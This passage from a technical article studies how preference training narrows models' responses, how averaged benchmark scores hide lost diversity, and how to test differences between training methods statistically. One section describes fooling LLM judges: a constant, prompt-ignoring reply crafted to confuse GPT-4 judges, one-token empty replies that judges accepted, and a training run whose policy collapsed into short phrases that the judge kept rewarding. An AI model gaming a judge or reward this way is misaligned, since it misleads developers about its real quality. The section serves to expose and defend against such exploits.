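After one round at $\beta=1$, the policy matches the vote shares exactly, but by round 12 the minority's share is below 1%. Ten rounds at $\beta=1$ lead to the same policy as one round at $\beta=0.1$, so a developer who reports $\beta$ but not how many times the reference model changed leaves out information needed to work out the final policy.

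The minority's odds have a half-life of $\beta\log 2/\Delta$ rounds, where $\Delta$ is the score gap. At $\beta=1$, the minority in a 51/49 split takes 115 rounds to fall below 1%, and the minority in a 90/10 split takes three. Entropy is a poor early warning because it drops by only 3% in the first round, while the minority's odds fall by a third. The log-odds fall by the same amount every round, so plotting them against rounds gives a straight line whose slope is the rate of collapse.

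The fixed gap is an assumption. As B becomes rarer, so do comparisons that include it. At round 12, only about 15 of every 1,000 pairs drawn from the policy contain both A and B, so a new reward model would be fitted on little evidence about how many people still prefer B.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse such a loop with fewer simplifications. They study identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that works with the probability of winning a comparison instead of its log-odds. Written with $\beta$ as the KL weight (they use the same letter for its inverse), each round gives

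$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{\rho}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\rho}\exp\!\left(\frac{w_t(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The parameter $\rho$ controls how closely the reference model follows the current policy. At 0 the reference stays fixed, and at 1 the current policy replaces it each round. The term $w_t(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a randomly sampled response, which comes from the current policy with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise from a fixed source.

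For the 60/40 vote, A's win probability is always 0.1 higher than B's, regardless of the sampling. With $\rho=1$ and $\beta=1$, the log-odds therefore grow by 0.1 per round rather than the 0.405 calculated earlier, and the minority falls below 1% at round 46 instead of round 12. The choice of training method can thus change the speed of collapse about fourfold with the same votes and KL weight.

Their entropy-collapse theorem covers two cases. If $\rho=1$, entropy eventually falls in every round and approaches zero, and the top response takes all the probability. If $\rho$ is below 1, the fixed reference model prevents complete collapse, but the top response's share eventually reaches at least

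$$1-\frac{1}{\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\delta}{2\beta(1-\rho)}\right)-1}.$$

Here $\delta$ is $1-\lambda$ times the smallest difference between neighbours in the ranking in their win probability against responses from the fixed source. A smaller $\beta$ or a $\rho$ closer to 1 raises this lower limit.

The limit can be very loose in the two-response case. With $\beta=0.1$, $\rho=0.9$, $\lambda=0.5$ and a neutral fixed reference, it guarantees A a probability of at least 60%, while solving the update directly gives 99.995%. The limit also fails for some fixed references, although the theorem is stated for all of them. In the long run, the log-odds of A equal the fixed reference's log-odds plus $0.1/(\beta(1-\rho))$, which is 10 with these settings. If the fixed reference gives A a probability of one in a million, A ends up at about 2%, below the guaranteed 60%. The choice of fixed reference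 therefore matters more than Chen and colleagues suggest when they call the collapse largely insensitive to it.

The theorem also assumes that preferences are strongly transitive. This means the responses can be ranked so that, for any three, the highest beats the lowest at least as often as the highest beats the middle one or the middle one beats the lowest. Every Bradley-Terry model satisfies this, but the combined preferences of opposing camps may not. Among the 100 residents in the earlier example, expansion beats both the trial and the further study by 60 to 40, while the trial beats the study by 90 to 10. To meet the assumption, expansion would have to beat the study by at least 90 to 10.

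The IPO update gives a less orderly path for these residents. With $\beta=1$, a fully refreshed reference and all samples from the current policy, the trial leads for the first four rounds because it does very well against the study. That advantage shrinks as the study becomes rarer. Expansion takes the lead at round five and eventually displaces the other two, so a researcher who stopped after two rounds would have identified the wrong survivor.

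Chen and colleagues prove that the policy can oscillate indefinitely if preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A single low entropy measurement might then reflect a temporary peak in one response's share. They also prove that the policy settles down if $\rho$ and $\lambda/\beta$ are small enough, so anchoring to a fixed reference and mixing in outside responses can stabilise training.

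Their main experiments use scores from HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated on several qualities. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, they picked one quality at random and converted the difference in ratings into a probability, so that a one-point lead became a 73% preference. This produced 4,924 strongly transitive sets of preferences and 118 cyclic ones. They then applied the update formula 3,000 times to each set. Average final entropy on the transitive sets fell almost to zero as $\rho$ or $\lambda/\beta$ increased, and the cyclic sets oscillated more.

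These experiments support the theory for preferences with a realistic structure, but they don't include training a language model. The probabilities also come from differences in ratings, not from counts of how many people preferred each response. Entropy measured during real training would include effects that the formula omits, such as unfinished optimisation, reward errors and the influence of one prompt on another. The OLMo 2 measurements by Khoriaty and colleagues show a real model's diversity score falling from stage to stage, but each stage used a different kind of training, so they can't be used to estimate a half-life for a minority preference.

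## Why a single benchmark score can hide lost diversity

Developers usually judge a trained model by its benchmark scores, but those scores can rise while a minority preference disappears from the model's responses. Most benchmarks score each response separately and average the scores, so the result doesn't measure how much responses to the same prompt differ. Averaging over people, tasks or qualities can hide further losses.

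### Averaging over responses

Let $s(x,y)$ be the score that a benchmark gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The benchmark result of a policy $\pi$ is

$$B(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,s(x,y)\Big].$$

For each prompt, the sum is a weighted average of scores, and a weighted average can't exceed the highest score in it. If $y^*(x)$ is the highest-scoring response that the policy can write to prompt $x$, then

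$$B(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[s(x,y^*(x))\big].$$

The right-hand side is the result of a policy that always writes $y^*(x)$. Replacing a varied policy with its single best response to each prompt therefore never lowers the result, and raises it unless, on every prompt, all the policy's responses have the same score.

Suppose a benchmark compares each response with a fixed response from an older model and records the share of people who prefer the new one. Response A, which supports car-free streets, wins 60% of the time, and response B, which opposes them, wins 55%. A policy that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time scores 58%. If it stops writing B, its score rises to 60%. If both responses won 60% of the time, the policy would score 60% whether it expressed both views or only one.

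The proof applies to accuracy, average ratings, average reward and win rates against a fixed opponent. A large and varied panel of judges doesn't change this, because each response still ends up with one average score. The proof fails if the opponent can adapt. When preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same move loses to an opponent who learns to counter it.

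Variety in itself doesn't raise the average score, so a developer can't infer from a good score that a policy's responses are still varied. This doesn't mean that narrower policies usually score higher, since a policy that collapses onto a poor response will score badly.

Scores based on several responses to a prompt can avoid the problem, though some do so only partly. Pass@k, which is common in mathematics and programming, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Suppose one model is right half the time on every problem, and another is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest. Both are 50% accurate, but with 16 attempts the first model's pass@16 is 99.998% and the second's is still 50%. Pass@k therefore rewards a model for trying something else when its usual answer is wrong. It doesn't reward different correct solutions, since one correct response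 repeated 16 times gets full marks. It also requires a correct answer, which a question about car-free streets doesn't have. Entropy, the Vendi Score and most coverage measures describe a set of responses as a whole, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

### A constant reply that beat real models

A policy that always writes its best response to each prompt at least answers the prompt. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested models that ignored the prompt and always returned the same text. With GPT-4 as the judge, their most successful text won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after a correction for length and 83.0% on Arena-Hard-Auto, and it scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. These results matched or beat those of the best real models on the leaderboards at the time.

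The trick relied on a weakness of the judge as well as on averaging. Zheng and colleagues designed the text to confuse the judge about what it was comparing, and constant replies containing only self-praise won less than 1% of the time. Still, the winning model had no diversity, and readers could not tell this from its scores.

Judges have improved unevenly since then. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges ten replies with no content, such as a punctuation mark, and asked whether they matched a reference answer. On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted these replies 66% of the time on average and GPT-4o 10%, while o1 and Claude 4 accepted them less than 1% of the time. These error rates for checking answers aren't comparable with the win rates above. Zhao and colleagues also trained judges on 20,000 extra examples of empty openings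 labelled as wrong, which brought their error rate close to zero.

Researchers discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. The policy began to write only short opening phrases, and the judge kept rewarding them. The collapse didn't show in the reward, but response length fell below 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) proposes testing a judge before use by showing it pairs of identical responses and counting how often it declares a winner. In the paper's main study, a judge passed this test but failed a separate test of usefulness. Such checks can catch faulty judges, but an average score could hide lost diversity even if the judge were perfect.

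### Averaging over people

Suppose 80 of a model's users belong to a majority and 20 to a minority. The table gives the share of responses that satisfy each group before and after training:

| | Majority | Minority | Average over users | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After | 75% | 30% | 66% | 52.5% |

The average over users rises by 6 points while the minority's satisfaction halves. If the minority is a share $\eta$ of users, each point the majority gains can offset a loss of $(1-\eta)/\eta$ points for the minority, which is 4 points when the minority is 20% of users and 19 points when it is 5%.

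*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) compares the average over comparisons with the average over groups for models trained with DPO. For each recorded choice, it computes the preference margin, which is the log-probability the model gives the chosen response minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. It then groups the choices by the annotators' education. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, the groups with the fewest comparisons tended to have margins below both averages. The average over comparisons gives these groups little weight, so their poor results barely affect it.

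There is little evidence about any single group. Imai and colleagues tested 425 examples per dataset, so a group that supplied 3% of them would have about 13. An average margin can also mislead because margins have no upper limit. If a model starts with a margin of 1 on each of ten comparisons, and training changes the margins to 10 on three and −1 on seven, the average rises from 1 to 2.3, although the model now favours the chosen response in only three of the ten. Reporting the share of comparisons with a positive margin would show this drop.

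MixDPO itself changes how DPO treats the strength of preferences. DPO multiplies every difference in implied reward by the same fixed $\beta$. MixDPO learns a distribution of values for $\beta$ and minimises

$$-\log\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)\big],$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in implied reward between the chosen and rejected responses, before multiplication by $\beta$. On PRISM, this raised both averages of the preference margin relative to DPO for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. But $\beta$ is always positive, so the method can represent people who feel more or less strongly about a choice, but not people who would choose the opposite.

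Imai and colleagues also report that MixDPO improved overall quality. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, MixDPO's win rate on PRISM against the model before preference training was 62.3%, compared with 51.1% for DPO. Their appendix lists 64.0% and 58.7% for what appears to be the same setting, a lead of 5.3 points rather than 11.2. On HH-RLHF, the same version of MixDPO had a win rate of 58.2%, compared with 69.3% for DPO. The claim that MixDPO helps groups without lowering the average therefore doesn't hold for this version on every dataset.

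Weighting groups equally doesn't fully solve the problem either. If nine groups gain 5 points each and a tenth loses 45, the average over groups stays the same, so a report also needs to include the result for the worst-served group.

### Averaging over tasks and qualities

An overall score may combine accuracy, safety and diversity, and a diversity score may itself combine several measures. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) applied four training methods to the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model: DPO, ORPO, KTO (which learns from separate good and bad examples) and PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF). They scored the resulting models on factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity (whether a refusal also offers a constructive alternative).

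The diversity score averaged three measures: embedding distance, a measure based on logical entailment, and the adjusted count of distinct n-grams. This combined score was similar for all the methods, but the embedding measure alone showed that every method except ORPO had reduced diversity compared with the model before preference training.

In the study of Olmo 3 by Karouzos and colleagues, such components moved in opposite directions. Between the base model and the final Think model, the adjusted n-gram score on creative writing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The average of the two rose from 0.39 to 0.50. A report with only this average would show a 30% gain in diversity, although the stories had become much more alike in meaning.

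Averaging over tasks can hide a loss in the same way. Suppose a benchmark has 15 equally varied tasks, two of which concern contested values. A model could lose all its variety on those two tasks while its average diversity fell by only 13%. Its score on a quality benchmark may not change. In the EvoPref experiment, for example, EvoPref and ORPO had about the same accuracy on RewardBench, although their reported coverage differed by 12.5 points.

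### Quality and diversity in Olmo 3

In their Olmo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues measured both quality and diversity on the same models. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, mathematics, creative writing and questions about values. They drew 16 responses per prompt and removed any reasoning before the final answer.

One checkpoint is the base model. Six others come from two lines of models, Think and Instruct, which both go through training on example answers, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think learns from about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two other models. Instruct starts from Think's first checkpoint and trains on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The remaining six checkpoints, called RL-Zero, go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table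 gives the change in embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Line | Example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct end with almost the same diversity, but DPO accounts for very different shares of what they lost. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed little from Think because the first stage had already removed so much. Training on broader examples restored some diversity, raising it from Think's 38% to 62% during Instruct's first stage.

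The average Vendi Score, which measures the effective number of distinct responses, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. It fell to 1.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so 16 answers had little more variety in meaning than a single answer. Think's embedding distance fell by 78% on PRISM prompts. Its answers to these prompts still contradicted one another more often than they entailed one another, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected real differences of opinion or incoherence. Making the Think models answer without reasoning first did not restore the lost diversity, and it lowered accuracy on several tasks.

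On creative writing, quality and diversity moved in opposite directions:

| Model | Win rate against the base model | Effective number of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 6.9 |
| Think and Instruct, final | Over 97% | About 2.6 |
| RL-Zero | About 50% | About the same as the base model |

A leaderboard based on win rates would show an almost perfect improvement and omit the 63% loss of variety. The win rate may still be accurate for single stories. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, compared one story with another, and the base model is easy to beat because it never learned to follow writing instructions. Think or Instruct is probably the better choice for someone who wants one good story, but may not be for someone who asks for ten story ideas.

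The loss also affects tasks with correct answers when a user makes several attempts. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Think solved 87.7% on one attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, the order reversed: Think solved 95.7% and Instruct 98.2%. Majority voting, which here takes the most common of 16 answers, raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison uses two models that were both right about 49% of the time on a set of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model trained on mathematics gave correct answers that were twice as diverse as those from Think without its reasoning. Majority voting added 15 points for RL-Zero and 7 for Think.

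The effect depends on the task. Robert Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF reduced diversity in summarisation but, according to Skobelev and colleagues' summary, found no meaningful difference in instruction following. The Olmo 3 results add a breakdown by training stage and show that diversity losses can be large even when a judge strongly prefers the new model.

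### Views a model can no longer adopt

Benchmarks with neutral prompts measure what a model does by default. A narrow default does less harm if users can ask for something else. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) therefore distinguishes default collapse, in which answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, from a loss of steerability, in which the model gets worse at adopting another perspective on request. A model can have a very narrow default and still be fully steerable.

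Dierking and colleagues used everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, each expressing one end of a cultural dimension, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained a separate copy of each model towards each end, which made 12 runs per model. They tested the copies on new questions, including some about work and family, which they had left out of training. A question counted as steerable only if the model answered from each side when instructed to.

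After training on example answers, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 all chose the trained side by default on nearly all new questions. This happened early in the first pass through the data, while steerability started high and declined as training continued. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1 had the same two effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the loss of steerability worse. Steerability declined later in training when the models answered in their own words, so some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing action from a list could still argue for it.

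When the models failed to follow an instruction, they usually also failed to recognise which action expressed the requested view, so refusal explains only a small part of the loss. Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama checkpoints to recognise the two views. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while default answers stayed mostly the same. The recognition questions resembled the steering instructions, so some of the improvement may come from the similar wording.

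The Llama checkpoints before and after this repair would score similarly on a benchmark with only neutral prompts. Yet before the repair, a user who asked for the opposing view would rarely have got it. We can't infer from the experiment how much steerability deployed models have lost, because it deliberately pushed each model towards one side, whereas commercial training combines many goals.

Since an average reward gives no credit for variety, Dierking and colleagues propose adding a separate term for it to the training objective. With $\beta$ as the KL weight, the objective for one prompt is

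$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,q).$$

Here $p_\pi$ is the distribution of perspectives in the policy's responses, $q$ is the distribution the developer wants, and $\gamma$ is the weight on matching it. They prove that the extra term changes how often each perspective appears but leaves the proportions of responses within a perspective as ordinary RLHF would set them. For two perspectives, the log-odds are a weighted average of the RLHF log-odds and the target log-odds, with weight $\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)$ on the target. With a 60/40 vote, a neutral reference model and $\beta=0.1$, ordinary training produces a 98/2 split. Adding a 60/40 target changes this to 90/10 at $\gamma=0.1$ and 68/32 at $\gamma=0.9$.

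To save samples, the practical version of the method pools responses to many prompts before comparing them with the target. A model could then match a 60/40 target by always taking one side on 60% of the prompts and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target more natural because they want perspectives to appear in the target proportions across all the relevant prompts in actual use. But a pooled target doesn't protect the range of views on any one question, and a diversity score pooled over prompts would not reveal the loss of that range. They have tested the method in only two settings, where it moved the proportions closer to the target while the reward favoured one side of a different dimension.

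### When less variety is an improvement

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes. Suppose a model gives each of two correct solutions 25% of the time and each of five wrong answers 10% of the time. Its effective number of answers, at order 1, is 6.3. Training then removes the errors, which raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. If the two solutions remain equally common, the effective number falls to 2, although no correct solution has disappeared. If the model always gives the same correct solution, the number falls to 1, and accuracy is still 100%.

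Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured embedding distance among all 16 responses and again among the correct ones, and compared the falls:

| Task | Share of the fall that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
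| HumanEval (short programs) | Under 10% |

On HumanEval, almost all of the lost variety was among errors, while on IFEval most of it was among acceptable answers. The loss among correct answers can be small in absolute terms. The effective number of distinct correct answers was 1.7 for the base model, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the final models on most of the six tasks and 2.1 to 2.3 on IFEval. This comparison may understate the loss, because the Vendi Score tends to rise with the number of responses, and the base model had only about 8.5 correct answers out of 16, whereas the final models had about 15 on GSM8K.

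Shypula and colleagues (2025) defend preference training more strongly. Karouzos and colleagues report that Shypula's team found that preference-tuned models keep more diversity among their high-quality outputs. This can be true even if overall diversity falls. Suppose a base model writes 16 responses, but only two are good, and those two differ from each other. A tuned model writes 15 good responses of four kinds. The tuned model gives the user more good alternatives, even if the base model's responses are more varied overall.

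This defence works best when people agree on what counts as good. On a question about car-free streets, for example, a quality filter could remove the minority's view if the judge prefers the majority's. The removed responses would then look like errors. Before using such a filter, a researcher should check that people who hold the minority view also consider the removed responses poor.

The base model is also a questionable standard, because it may be more varied than people. The collision ratio that Skobelev and colleagues used on surveys can show this, because a ratio below 1 means a model's responses match each other less often than people's do. For free text or programs, the ratio uses average similarity instead of exact matches. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' solutions were more varied than people's and others were less varied. Fine-tuning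 on human solutions moved ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1.

If people split 60/40 between two answers, two people chosen at random give the same answer with probability $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$, called the collision probability. The ratio of a model's collision probability to the human one is 1.85 for a model that splits 98/2 and 0.96 for a model that splits 50/50. The 50/50 model is slightly too varied, so a fall in its diversity could bring it closer to people. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference between the human and model collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence of the human distribution from the model's, so a model that matches the human distribution closely must have about the right diversity. But a model that splits 40/60 also has a ratio of exactly 1, even though its proportions are the wrong way round.

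In the programming result, errors could account for some of the models' extra variety, because the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs may have included wrong ones. The result still shows that a fall in diversity is not enough to establish a loss of human preferences.

### Reporting quality and diversity together

Combining quality and diversity in one number would bring back the original problem, because a gain in one could offset a loss in the other. A useful report keeps them separate and gives, for the same models, prompts and sampling settings:

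- the average quality of single responses, and pass@k where answers can be right or wrong;
- the diversity of several responses to each prompt, with at least one measure of meaning, broken down by task;
- diversity among acceptable responses, with an explanation of who or what decided which were acceptable;
- results for each group of people, including the size of each group and the result for the worst-served one;
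- the success rate when users ask for a view that the model doesn't express by default;
- the same figures for the model before preference training and, where possible, for people.

Some of these figures are expensive because they require judgements from real people. A developer who can't afford them can still report the diversity of responses by task, but should not present it as evidence that human preferences were preserved.

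Once developers compete on a diversity score, they can game it. Entropy is highest when a policy writes every type of response equally often, including types that nobody wants. A developer could raise an n-gram score by rewarding unusual vocabulary, but in the Olmo 3 stories, vocabulary became more varied while meaning became less varied. A model that picked at random between one stock argument for car-free streets and one against them would score well on entropy and on contradiction between responses, even if it ignored the user's request.

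Raising the temperature is easier still, because it requires no training. Janiak and colleagues found that raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 increased diversity for every method they tested, and concluded that temperature can largely offset the effect of preference training. Karouzos and colleagues, however, conclude that changes made when the model is used can't repair the loss on their own. The disagreement may come partly from the measures, since Janiak and colleagues' score includes variety of wording, which temperature affects most. Responses in their tests also became less concise, so a developer who raises the temperature should measure quality again.

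Keeping at least one diversity measure out of training and model selection makes gaming harder, because a developer can't tune the model to it. People should also read a sample of the responses that the measure counts as different. If they can't say how two of those responses differ in substance, a higher score is no evidence that the model expresses more views.

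## Testing whether one alignment method preserves more diversity than another

If one method's models score higher on diversity than another's, the gap may come from the methods or from the particular training runs, prompts and responses used to compute the scores. A statistical test estimates how large a gap chance alone would produce. It can account only for sources of random variation that the researcher has sampled more than once.

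### What varies

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists sampling methods, hardware, random environments and evaluation procedures among the reasons a model's score changes between measurements, and adds that model judges also introduce significant uncertainty. Training adds variation too. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains that the seed of a fine-tuning run sets the order of the training batches and the starting values of the new parameters, so two runs with different seeds produce different models from the same data. Few researchers repeat their training runs, because each one is expensive. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning accuracy, did repeat them and found that the variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually use to calculate error bars.

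Suppose a researcher measures how often models give the minority's answer to contested questions, and compares a new training method with an old one. The estimated gap between the methods has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta)=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_{sp}^2}{SP}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{SPK}.$$

$S$ is the number of seeds per method, $P$ the number of prompts, and $K$ the number of responses each model gives to a prompt. The gap varies between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma_s$ and between prompts with $\sigma_p$. The third term covers prompts whose gap changes from seed to seed, and $\sigma_r$ is the noise from drawing one response from each model. Take illustrative values of 3, 20, 10 and 42 percentage points. With one run per method, 400 prompts and 16 responses to each, the standard error depends on what the researcher wants to claim:

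| Claim | Sources of chance included | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These two models differ on these 400 prompts | Responses | 0.5 points |
| These two models differ on prompts of this kind | Responses and prompts | 1.2 points |
| The two methods differ | Responses, prompts and seeds | 3.2 points |

A paper that reports an error of 0.5 points and concludes that one method is better understates the uncertainty sixfold. The third figure can't be calculated from the paper's results, because a single run per method doesn't show how much runs differ. Drawing 160 responses per prompt instead of 16 would leave it at 3.2 points, while training ten models per method would reduce it to 1.4.

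The same applies to annotators and judges. If the same 12 people label every response, adding prompts gives a more precise estimate of how those 12 people label, but other people might label differently. If one language model judges every response, its biases affect every score, and adding prompts won't average them out. A study therefore needs a sample of people to support a claim about people in general, and several judges to support a claim that doesn't depend on which judge was used.

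### Paired differences and clustered errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger population of questions. If two models answer the same questions, the researcher should subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error from those differences. Some questions are hard for both models, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty. If the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated gap compared with treating the scores as independent.

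The calculation assumes that the differences are independent, which fails when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or one question in ten languages. Miller recommends clustered standard errors. If $d_{i,c}$ is the difference on question $i$ in cluster $c$, $\bar d$ is the average difference, and $n$ is the number of questions, then

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_{i,c}-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

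The formula adds the deviations within each cluster before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction increase the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error of one model's score was three times the ordinary standard error.

Several responses to one prompt also form a cluster. If a collapsed model gives the same answer all 16 times to each of 100 prompts, and takes the majority's side on 60 of them, treating the 1,600 responses as independent gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. The correct figure is 4.9, because the model has produced only 100 independent observations. The smaller figure would be right if responses to the same prompt were independent, so the error is largest for the models that have lost the most diversity. It is safer to calculate one diversity score per prompt and treat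 that score as the observation. This also avoids counting the 120 pairs among 16 responses as 120 observations.

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% interval assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this method for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but argue that it estimates uncertainty inadequately when there are fewer than a few hundred.

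### A bootstrap over seeds and prompts

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data already collected. To cover both seeds and prompts, the researcher stores one difference for every combination of seed and prompt and then:

1. draws $S$ seeds at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all;
2. draws $P$ prompts in the same way;
3. averages the differences for the seeds and prompts drawn;
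4. repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

All the responses to a prompt stay together throughout. If the prompts come in clusters, the researcher draws whole clusters in the second step. If runs of the two methods are not paired, the researcher draws each method's seeds separately in the first step.

The procedure is unreliable with three seeds. Suppose the gaps for the three seeds are 2, 3 and 7 points, and the researcher resamples only the seeds. The probability that a resample draws the lowest value all three times is $1/27=3.7\%$. This is more than 2.5%, so the lower end of the 95% interval is the lowest observed value, 2. By the same reasoning, the upper end is the highest, 7. All three values fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so this "95%" interval contains the median only 75% of the time. A t-interval, which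 allows for the small sample, runs from −2.6 to 10.6 and includes zero.

Studies commonly use three seeds, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* did to measure the effect of training randomness. Even eight are few for detecting rare events. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calculates that an outcome that never occurs in eight runs could still have a true rate of up to 37%, so eight training runs without a collapse don't show that a method avoids it.

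### When runs are truly paired

Researchers often train each method with seeds 1 to 10 and subtract the results seed by seed. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows when this helps. With $n$ seeds,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{paired}})=\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{independent}})-\frac{2}{n}\,\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0,$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of the two methods' results and $\rho$ is their correlation across seeds. If the standard deviations are equal, pairing is worth as much as multiplying the number of runs by $1/(1-\rho)$. A correlation of 0.9 is worth ten times as many runs, a correlation of zero gains nothing, and a negative one makes pairing worse than independent runs.

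Sharma tested pairing runs by seed in an economic simulator, comparing learned tax policies with and without a basic income. The two versions differed only in that policy instrument, and each seed set the same initial conditions and random events for both. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the estimated effect on a measure of wealth inequality was −0.039 with or without pairing, but the 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it.

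Runs of two different alignment methods may have too little in common to be paired by seed. Runs of two DPO variants are paired if they start from the same adapter, use the same order of batches and differ only in one weight in the loss. But seed 7 of DPO and seed 7 of an evolutionary search may share only the number, because the DPO seed orders training examples while the search seed generates random changes to adapters. Pairing those runs would be arbitrary.

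Arbitrary pairing doesn't usually bias the comparison, but it makes the p-value depend on which runs happen to have the same number. With five runs per method and no correlation between them, pairing also widens the 95% interval by about 20%, because the multiplier is 2.78 for paired runs and 2.31 for independent ones. Sharma says that pairing loses no efficiency when the correlation is zero, which is true of the variance but not of the interval's width. Five seeds are also too few to show reliably whether the runs are correlated, since a correlation must exceed 0.88 to differ significantly from zero. It is better to determine from the training code, before seeing results, which random choices the two methods share.

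### Comparing two methods

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is for paired runs. Suppose six seeds give differences in coverage of +4, +7, −1, +3, +9 and +2 points in favour of the new method. The researcher ranks them by size, ignoring the sign, from 1 for −1 to 6 for +9. The positive differences have ranks that add up to 20, and the negative one has rank 1. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, which gives $2^6=64$ equally likely patterns of signs. In two of them, the negative differences have ranks that add up to 1 or less, and in another two, the positive differences do, so the p-value is $4/64=0.0625$. Equal differences share the average of their ranks, and *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) splits the ranks of zero differences evenly between the two sums.

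With $n$ pairs, the smallest possible p-value is $2/2^n$. This is 0.25 for three pairs, 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six, so a test with fewer than six pairs cannot reach the 5% level, however large the differences are.

A paired t-test on the same six differences gives a p-value of 0.04, which is below 5%. It uses the sizes of the differences but assumes that the differences are roughly normally distributed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses a sign-flip test, which flips the signs of the actual differences instead of their ranks and also gives 0.0625 here. The signed-rank and sign-flip tests assume that the differences are symmetric about zero when the methods are equally good. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a run collapsed, the paper uses McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs in which one method succeeds and the other fails.

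The Mann-Whitney test is the equivalent of Wilcoxon's test for unpaired runs, and compares every run of one method with every run of the other. Suppose the new method's coverage is 72, 78 and 80 in three runs, and the old method's is 70, 74 and 78. The new method's coverage is higher in six of the nine comparisons and tied in one, which gives $U=6.5$ if the tie counts as half. Three runs per method can't give a p-value below 0.10, and four can't give one below 0.029.

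The Vargha-Delaney effect size is the same count expressed as a share:

$$\hat A_{12}=P(X>Y)+\tfrac12P(X=Y)=\frac{U}{n_1n_2}$$

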